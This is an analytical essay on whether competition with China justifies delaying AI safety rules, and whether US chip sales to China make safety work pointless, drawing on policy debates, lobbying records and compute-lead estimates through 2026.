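# Does competition with China justify holding back AI safety and cooperation, and do chip sales make them pointless?

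## The argument from competition with China and the argument from chip sales

Competition with China comes up in most American debates about AI policy. Politicians, executives and lobbyists have made the race argument, which is that AI safety rules, slowdowns or international agreements should wait because they would let China overtake the United States. The separate chip-sales argument is that AI safety or cooperation work is pointless because the United States sells China the chips it needs to compete. Safety work here means research, testing, security measures and rules that aim to keep AI systems from causing severe harm or escaping human control.

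### Compute, chips and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers build these models with compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centers. During training, the chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributes most past gains in AI ability to the use of more compute. Developers also need chips to answer customers' queries with a finished model and to run experiments that might lead to a better one. A country short of chips trains weaker models and has less capacity to run them.

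Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Chinese firms such as Huawei make their own chips but lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the competition into compute, models and applications. According to the essay, America is far ahead in compute, which also gives it an advantage in models, while China's best chance is in applications such as manufacturing and drones.

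Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods to certain countries or require a licence for it. Here the goods are AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed the first controls on advanced AI chips in 2022, citing national security and foreign policy (Wilkins 2026, *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*). Smugglers still get chips into China, and Chinese companies can get around the controls by renting computing time in data centers abroad. They also make up for part of the shortage through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities cheaply.

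In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, subject to a 25% fee. Fortune (2026) reported that critics accused him of "selling out" national security. The H200 is well short of Nvidia's best chip. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, the licences cap exports to China at half the volume that goes to American customers and require customer checks meant to prevent military use.

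### The premises of the race argument

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets down a chain of reasoning that he often hears in conversations about AI safety. America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control; it can't slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't. That covers only slowing down. As an objection to safety rules and agreements too, the race argument rests on four premises:

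1. Contest: competition in AI has a meaningful winner.
2. Stakes: a Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of haste.
3. Speed: safety work costs a decisive amount of speed.
4. Reciprocity: China would not hold back if the United States did.

Contest, speed and reciprocity are factual claims, although each contains a forecast. Stakes is largely a value judgment, because it compares two different kinds of harm. Suppose a safety measure raises the chance of a Chinese lead, which would do harm *L*, by *p*, and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, which would do harm *C*, by *q*. Then the race argument defeats the measure only if *pL* > *qC*. Evidence can change our estimates of *p* and *q* and tell us something about what each harm would involve, but it can't settle how bad *L* is compared with *C*. Even someone who thinks *L* is enormous should accept a measure if *p* is small enough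 to keep *pL* below *qC*.

Whether anyone can win an AI race depends mostly on how suddenly AI improves. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares nuclear weapons with stealth bombers. When America had the atomic bomb, its enemies had nothing like it, whereas its stealth bombers were only slightly better than its enemies' planes. Alexander thinks AI is more like the bombers, unless a model crosses some threshold and then improves itself at runaway speed.

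The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept quiet about the methods behind o1, its first "reasoning" model, but rivals learned from its release in September 2024 that the approach worked, and China's DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that the best case for a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. They doubt it would be enough to secure such a lead, because they expect diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity.

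They wrote that in May 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Amodei runs Anthropic and is in a position to know. His account makes the contest premise harder to dismiss than it was in the spring, but doesn't establish it, because a rival whose AI starts helping to build its successor a few months later also speeds up.

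Anthropic very much wants America ahead, but it warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line. It claims only that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together, the Chinese government would have had first use of it. This is probably the most defensible form of the contest premise. It makes a temporary lead valuable, and that value can be weighed against other goods. It doesn't give anyone what national-security writers call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that the other side can never answer it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson interviewed, doubts that superintelligence would confer such an advantage, and reports that nuclear specialists find it hard to believe. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a lead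 would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. The relevant evidence is the history of how technologies spread, along with estimates of compute and of the pace of self-improvement.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, has stated the stakes premise most directly: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic gives reasons to fear a Chinese lead in particular. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that limit. AI would also strengthen China's military.

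The stakes premise is in tension with the strong version of the contest premise. If AI can go from ordinary to overwhelming in a few weeks, nobody gets to test the intermediate versions, so control is most likely to fail under those conditions. Astral Codex Ten makes this argument, and it seems right. People who expect a sudden, permanent victory have the most reason to fear that an unaligned AI will be the winner, whichever country built it.

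A proponent can still reply that a delay would buy little safety, so that *q* is small. Amodei used to think so. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two today could greatly reduce the risk. Surveys and experiments can show how experts and the public judge these risks, and how people behave in a simulated race, but they can't determine how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to avoid Chinese dominance.

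The speed premise can be tested more directly with numbers than the others, but a slowdown is decisive only in relation to the lead it reduces. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of the rules under discussion at 1–2% of the cost of training a model. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that compliance slows a whole organisation by more than its share of the budget. It also lays out a decision tree. If recursive self-improvement happens and the race is close, every month matters, and rules that slow developers noticeably are a disaster. If it happens and America has a durable advantage, a six-month delay might be fine. If AI improves gradually, the answer depends on whether models or applications decide the outcome, and on whether the rules cover businesses that apply AI or only the companies that train it. The same law can therefore be harmless or ruinous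 depending on the state of the race, which is a good reason not to treat all regulation alike.

China's experience counts against the idea that a heavy compliance burden by itself loses a race, though the evidence is rough. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, notes that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. Under its 2023 rules, developers must register public models and test them on thousands of questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be "correct" by the censors' standard. Some companies waited months for permission, and others left the field. Sheehan adds that regulation didn't cause the catch-up, and that American companies have since regained some ground through better access to capital and compute. Most of this regulation concerns censorship,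 so we can learn little from it about how burdensome testing for catastrophic risks would be.

The evidence on whether China would reciprocate is what Chinese officials and laboratories do, and what rivals have agreed on before. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's September essay "fearmongering". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) finds that officials were angry mainly about how Amodei talked about China, and that the wider Chinese policy community is sceptical of a slowdown but doesn't reject it. Sheehan accepts that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. That is a reason to want an enforceable agreement, and it doesn't show that one is out of reach. Formal models are useful mainly for working out what would change the incentives.

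### Three versions of the chip-sales argument

People mean quite different things when they say that chip sales make safety work pointless.

One version of the argument from chip sales is that if China can buy good chips, America's compute lead shrinks, and restraint becomes either too risky or futile, because China will build whatever America declines to build. (The compute lead is the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute, counted either in installed chips or in chips added in a year.) This version keeps all the premises of the race argument and adds that the lead is gone. The worry is serious. Amodei wrote that America's ability to slow down "will be limited by the lead", and Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to make companies skip precautions and governments reluctant to regulate. But both conclude that Washington should restrict the chips. Concluding that it should drop safety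 work instead requires treating the sales as fixed and the safety work as optional, which is odd because the government that licenses the sales can also stop them. Compute estimates can show how far sales shrink the lead.

Another version attacks the race argument as insincere. On this view, a government that sells its rival the key input can't believe what it says about a race, so its reason for resisting safety rules fails. Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, describes the Trump administration as wanting to lead the race while helping China catch up. Raw Story's *'Square that circle'* (2026) reports a similar complaint from the technology columnist Kevin Roose. After Jensen Huang was removed as head of Nvidia in November, The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026) contrasted AI leaders' talk of an existential Chinese threat with Nvidia's help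 in keeping China competitive.

Selling chips to China can be consistent with wanting to win. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes two rival strategies for technological leadership, one of dominating world markets by selling advanced chips and one of walling China off from them. The Washington Examiner, which opposes the sales, lists the claim that selling keeps China "addicted" to American technology and stops it from developing its own. Brookings considers looser controls defensible if superintelligence isn't imminent. But selling is much harder to reconcile with the belief that every month counts. Anyone willing to give up part of the lead now for market share later needs to explain why they wouldn't also give up part of it for safety. Even so, hypocrisy in Washington wouldn't make the premises of the competition argument false, because a Chinese lead could be dangerous whether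 or not American officials act as if it were. The evidence for this version of the chip-sales argument is the public record of speeches, licences and lobbying. At most, that record discredits a reason for delay, and it gives no reason to stop safety work.

These two versions are also in tension, because the claim about the lead requires that leads matter a great deal, while the claim about sincerity casts doubt on whether the people in charge think they do.

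The remaining version is about leverage. China wants access to chips, so selling them without conditions gives away what America might have traded for an agreement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* reproduces a commentary that called the H200 decision a massive concession for which "we got nothing in exchange". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that America must be prepared to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. America would give up the throttling in exchange for pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI advances.

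Chip sales don't make an agreement hopeless, though, since a government that has allowed sales can still threaten to stop them. That threat may provide limited leverage, however. An expert comments in Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that hardware controls alone won't keep China from developing advanced AI. Demands for tighter controls can also harm the talks. Amodei's essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and Beijing officially replied within days, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. To learn whether agreements between rivals have depended on this kind of pressure, we can look at the diplomatic record.

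### Rivalry as a reason to hurry safety work

Competition with China can also be a reason to strengthen AI safety and cooperation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the race argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling oversight will bring security through dominance. Abiri argues that a race without guardrails endangers all sides. If competition tempts everyone to cut corners, testing and security become more urgent, and an agreement has to be ready before a crisis.

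Some supporters of this view appeal to national advantage. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, an early post on AI agents, observed that a country hasn't won anything if it rushes ahead and falls into chaos. *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that China will win if nobody uses American technology, and that common standards give people a reason to trust that technology. Security is perhaps the clearest example of safety helping a country compete, because measures that stop an AI system from escaping a data center also help keep Chinese spies out.

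All of this is compatible with believing that a Chinese lead would be bad. But it depends on safety work reducing accidents, theft or distrust by enough to justify the time it takes, and that has to be shown for each measure. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, Pethokoukis (2026) asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the breakthrough AI of late 2022. The exercise is fair, but it supports wanting to be first more than it supports any particular view of testing.

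### Four policies that people confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from treating every restriction as a unilateral halt.

Disclosure and testing rules leave developers free to keep improving their models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on publishing safety policies, protecting whistleblowers, testing models for abilities such as hacking critical infrastructure, and reporting the results. The federal order of June 2026 created a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful models thirty days before release.

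Hardly anyone proposes one-sided slowing, in which the United States would limit its own progress whatever China did. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* presents a dialogue in which an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause while the supporter keeps asking for a mutual one. It also quotes the campaign group PauseAI and the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Krueger, all asking for international action.

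Amodei proposes pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. In the middle step of his plan, companies in democratic countries would coordinate a slowdown by agreeing on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law makes such coordination difficult.

A verified mutual slowdown would bind China too, and each side would have some way to check the other's data centers. Such a deal could stop the training of new models while letting existing ones keep running.

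Actual proposals mix these. Amodei's follow-up essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, proposes risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators placed inside companies, as well as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. An objection to the speed limit may not apply to the audits.

| Policy | What an opponent using the race argument would have to show |
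|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing rules | The cost in speed is large enough to change who leads. China's willingness to reciprocate hardly matters. |
| One-sided slowing | China would keep going and could take a lead whose harm exceeds the safety gained. |
| Slowing coordinated among democracies | The slowdown would last longer than the democracies' lead over China can cover. |
| Verified mutual slowdown | China would refuse or could cheat undetected, or the benefits lost by waiting outweigh the safety gained. |

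## Speeches, bills and lobbying: where competition with China was used against AI rules

Before anyone proposed a law on AI safety, American technology companies were warning that regulation would help China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of those companies, traces the argument through debates over antitrust, privacy and industrial policy. In 2018 a photographer caught Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included an answer in case anyone suggested breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021, when the House was considering bills to curb the largest platforms, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that the bills would harm national security. Twelve former senior defence officials signed a letter that said much the same. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations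 that big technology companies funded or had links with.

The American Edge Project joined that campaign with advertisements warning that breaking up American technology companies would help China. Facebook, now Meta, had given the group its first $4 million. None of the main bills became law. The companies also had many other objections, and the Senate never held a floor vote, so it's hard to say how much the argument about China contributed.

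In 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that a federal data protection bill could make American companies less competitive in an AI race with China. People who make this argument tend to assume that Chinese companies can use personal data however they like. AI Now replies that China was writing its own data protection law and getting tougher on Alibaba and Tencent over antitrust. Competition with China also became an argument for public spending in industrial policy. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, led a government commission on AI and then its private successor, and both treated AI as a strategic national asset.

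AI Now thinks industry has used the antitrust version of the argument cynically. Companies had already used the argument against quite different laws, which suggests they didn't arrive at it by thinking about the particular risks of AI. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to reject it. Breaking up Facebook might have strengthened its Chinese competitors, even though Zuckerberg stood to lose from a breakup.

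### SB 1047

The first big fight over AI safety law was in California in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers test any model that cost more than $100 million to train and take precautions against catastrophic harm. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that it would weaken America's position as the world's technology leader. Four days later the NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital investors, told the Assembly that the bill would undermine innovation, California's economy and American leadership in AI.

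OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once in its letter of 21 August, when arguing that regulation should be federal. It said a clear national framework would help America "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". Strictly speaking, this is an argument about who should write the rules. OpenAI also warned that engineers would leave the state, and pointed out that Nancy Pelosi and other Californians in Congress opposed the bill.

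The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) didn't mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security, and thought the state might have to act alone if Congress didn't.

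Newsom's veto message may not give all his reasons. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, and Newsom began the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Still, nothing in the public record suggests that competition with China decided the matter, and the bill's design and the local industry's interests are enough to explain the veto.

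### Washington against the states

Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight in January 2025. Abiri notes that Trump described AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". But the Republican platform had promised the repeal months earlier, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

In February Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Vance was more direct about China in a May interview with the New York Times. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might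 then find themselves enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Vance presented this reciprocity premise as a worry rather than a certainty.

Companies meanwhile asked the White House for help against state laws. In a filing that Abiri quotes, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state AI regulation. It also asked for the freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and cited China in support of that request too.

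On 22 May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Supporters said that America would lose the race to China without it. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Many of the moratorium's opponents were Republicans, including governors who wanted to keep their powers and senators who worried about children's safety and musicians' rights. Few of them denied that there was a race with China. This is probably the clearest test of the China argument in the record, because supporters made it openly to a receptive Congress and still lost.

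The administration's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July under the title *Winning the Race*. It told federal agencies to remove rules that held AI back, and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where to send money. But the administration evidently thought some safety work belonged in a strategy for winning, because the plan also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and stricter enforcement of export controls.

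Newsom signed a second California bill, the disclosure law SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Wiener had written it after an expert panel appointed by Newsom recommended an approach based on transparency. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI asked the state to accept federal or European commitments in place of its own requirements. SB 53 placed much lighter requirements on developers than the bill Newsom had vetoed. Competition with China can't explain why he rejected one and signed the other, because the competition looked, if anything, closer in 2025, after the release of DeepSeek's reasoning model.

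Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, said that New York's RAISE Act would open the door for China to win. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened version of the bill in December.

Trump kept trying to override the states. In November 2025 he wrote that without a single federal standard China would "easily catch us in the AI race". Congress declined to add such a provision to the annual defence bill, so on 11 December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect in January.

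The next serious attempt came from Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a bill to suspend state AI laws for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page text applied to state laws on AI development and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call quoted a safety group complaining that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The dispute was about states' powers and the strength of the federal rules that would replace state laws.

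Competition with China is a better argument against a patchwork of state laws than against AI rules altogether. Fifty different state laws might well slow companies down, but a single national law would solve that problem, and it could be strict. Anyone arguing against all rules would also have to show what burden the rules themselves impose.

In a January 2026 memorandum on how quickly the armed forces should adopt AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Of everything officials said in these two years, this comes closest to openly accepting a safety risk for the sake of speed. But the memorandum did not concern the regulation of companies, and Hegseth could impose its policy on the Pentagon without persuading a legislature.

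### September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been making the race argument for months before AI companies asked for a slowdown. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At an event in early September, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and that there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing several days later, on 12 September, so Bessent was not replying to it, although people sometimes read his remarks that way.

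Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination. The heads of three leading AI companies, including one that had cited China in arguing against SB 1047, were now telling Washington that competition was not a good enough reason to keep going at full speed.

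Trump answered from Ireland on 13 September. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details. He said America was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he accepted "some guardrails, some safety measures" but didn't want America to "lose our edge in the global competition on this with China". He called the issue a top priority and proposed a meeting with industry leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted Congress to act at once to slow development.

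The next day Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He also claimed that China had no intention of holding AI back, and that Xi Jinping had recently said so. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, notes that Trump didn't say where Xi had announced this. The claim about Xi was Trump's only evidence in these posts that China wouldn't reciprocate.

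ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he gave several reasons besides China. He argued that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, and that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. He also praised AI and data centers in the posts as an engine of economic development. Anyone who believes the danger is a hoax would see nothing to gain from a slowdown, and would have reason to reject one even without competition from China.

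Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, report that the administration flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down, citing the race with China. But when Bessent discussed those calls on CNBC on 21 September, he talked mainly about liability. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him accusing the companies of warning about extinction while asking the government to protect them from lawsuits. He said the companies should take responsibility for themselves and "can slow down any time they want to." David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, had made the same point on social media.

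This is odd coming from someone who thinks there is no day after tomorrow if China wins. A slowdown delays AI development equally whether companies choose it or a law requires it. Perhaps Bessent and Sacks were only calling the companies' bluff. If they meant it, they objected to the government taking responsibility for a slowdown, and China was a secondary concern.

Before a meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent also told Axios that America was open to discussions with Beijing on "avoiding shared risks". In early October he criticised alarmism but agreed that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

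Congress didn't pass AI rules. In late September, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only measure it could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The China argument may have contributed by giving Republican leaders a reason not to hurry. But Congress had failed for years to agree on much narrower AI rules, and an election was weeks away. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, didn't accept that there was a trade-off. In *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026), he says Congress can guard against the more serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead".

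### The case for speed

The officials' remarks are scattered, but together they make a better argument than any one of them makes alone. Bessent makes the most important point, that a country that regulates too little can usually correct the mistake later, but might not get the chance if China pulled far enough ahead. Trump adds that winning would itself help with the risks. The Action Plan suggests how it might, since it says the country with the largest AI industry will set the standards everyone else uses. On this view, a slowdown would let a government that cares less about the risks write the rules. Vance adds the worry that a pause would be one-sided.

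Vance also asked in Paris whether safety rules requested by a large company would protect the public or the company. That is a fair question about any incumbent, and it applies to Amodei and Altman. Bessent's answer to China was to encourage more competition. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he told Congress on 15 September that Chinese firms were distilling America's closed models, and that the United States should develop more open ones.

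This is a strong objection to a long one-sided halt, but a much weaker one to testing and disclosure. Losing control of an AI system could also be impossible to correct, so the point about irreversible mistakes applies to both sides of the comparison. A lead helps with the risks only if the leader uses some of it to address them. Anyone who says that America must win first and regulate afterwards should be able to say what would count as having won, and none of these officials did.

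### Abiri's three promises

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes the most systematic attack on this reasoning. Abiri doesn't dispute that there is a race, and asks only whether deregulation would help a country win it. The Regulation Sacrifice is the view that any extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. Abiri attributes three promises to this view and thinks all of them are false.

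The first promise is a durable lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If an advantage disappears within months, it makes no sense to give up lasting protections to get it. The figures come from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which compared the scores of the best American and Chinese chatbots on a public leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer. Such votes are weak evidence of hacking or military ability. Matt Sheehan observes that American companies have since regained some ground. Even a lead of a few months could be worth having if AI is improving quickly enough, or if the leader can use the time to find and fix its own security holes.

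The second promise is that deregulation speeds up innovation. Abiri thinks the opposite is often true, because clear rules reduce uncertainty, and companies report that good internal governance makes development smoother. Abiri compares AI with the car industry, which environmental standards didn't destroy, and credits those standards with creating Tesla and BYD. Abiri acknowledges in a note that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental law, and one review cited there concludes that the effects on competitiveness are generally small. That makes it unlikely that ordinary AI regulation would be ruinous, but car makers had years to adapt to new standards, and the people who worry most about China think in months. This is the least convincing of Abiri's three replies, and it needs evidence about AI companies.

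The third promise is greater national security. Abiri replies that removing safeguards makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, helps more people make biological weapons in the medium term, and in the long term encourages countries to deploy systems they can't control. The argument about control seems right to me, but the harm from uncontrolled systems still has to be weighed against the harm from a Chinese lead.

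Abiri's own first reply weakens the argument about biological weapons. If capabilities spread to China within months, and Chinese companies then publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, American rules on American models can only delay the danger. Some of the safeguards Abiri wants to keep would still work. For example, a company that checks orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous one whichever country's model helped to design it. Rules on what models may do are more vulnerable to the spread of AI, so its speed is a reason to seek an agreement with China on them as well as a domestic law.

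Abiri also argues against an extreme position, the Regulation Sacrifice. Hegseth's memorandum comes close to it, but Johnson and Thune accepted guardrails, the Action Plan included safety testing, and even Trump conceded in Ireland that there could be some rules. Their position is that safety measures are fine as long as they don't make America lose its lead. Answering them requires showing how much a given measure would reduce that lead.

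## Cost estimates: how much of the American lead safety rules would use up

Estimating how much of its lead over China the United States would lose to safety rules requires estimates of both the lead and the cost of the rules. People measure the lead by compute, by the months between comparable models, or by how widely businesses use AI, and they get quite different results.

### The lead in compute

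Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies owned more than 70% of the world's installed AI compute and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, a ratio of about fourteen to one. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing time, so the real ratio is probably lower.

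ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That includes about 0.9 million made domestically, 0.46 million bought legally, 0.45 million smuggled in and 1 million rented abroad. A colleague's separate estimate, based on how much compute China's models would need, came to nearly the same total. Epoch AI puts the world total at 20 million, so if America could use all the rest, its lead over China would be about six to one.

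Other recent figures fall between these. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one, and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. RAND's older *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave America 77% of total compute and China 12%, or a little over six to one. The estimates probably differ more because of what people counted than because of any trend.

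The American lead may be larger when measured by the computing power of the chips added each year. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. This shows how little China can make for itself, though it isn't a ratio between the two countries, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker.

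Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They estimated how much electricity its machines could use from the cooling units on the buildings, and which chips the machines contained from Huawei's sales figures. They concluded that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about fourteen times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Huawei site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

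We can't infer much about national totals from two sites, because China could spread its chips over more places. But Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so Chinese companies would probably struggle to run the biggest American training jobs at any one site. China is mainly short of chips, rather than data center capacity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect America to have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds by the end of 2026, and they count over 24 gigawatts in China, a ratio of little more than two to one.

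### The lead in months

Most estimates of the gap in months use open-weight models, because anyone can test them and the best one is Chinese. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights, or trained parameters, became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. Three earlier flagship models that Raschka lists were 71 to 130 days behind when they came out, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

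Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. Barry puts the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro (April 2026) five months or eight to nine months behind, depending on which closed models count as its equals. Developers can also tune a model to a public test, so public scores may make open models look closer than they are.

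Wang thinks the leading American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that the lead was "several months or more". The gap may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said it could be nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Three to nine months is a reasonable working range, but the evidence has a large gap because these tests cover only publicly available models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Those private models matter most to anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, since they may be helping to build their successors.

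### The lead in deployment

Deployment is harder to quantify, and China may well be ahead on it in some industries. Zhou (2026) reports in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* that the survey's results were very favourable to Chinese AI in the physical world, including robotics and manufacturing. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers pursue goals other than frontier capability partly because of government policy and partly because of constraints on the industry.

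In software, however, Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, finds the products built on DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi worse than he would expect from the quality of the underlying models. Deployed AI systems also need chips to run on, and Parrack estimates that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many of them.

### How Alexander reaches 1%

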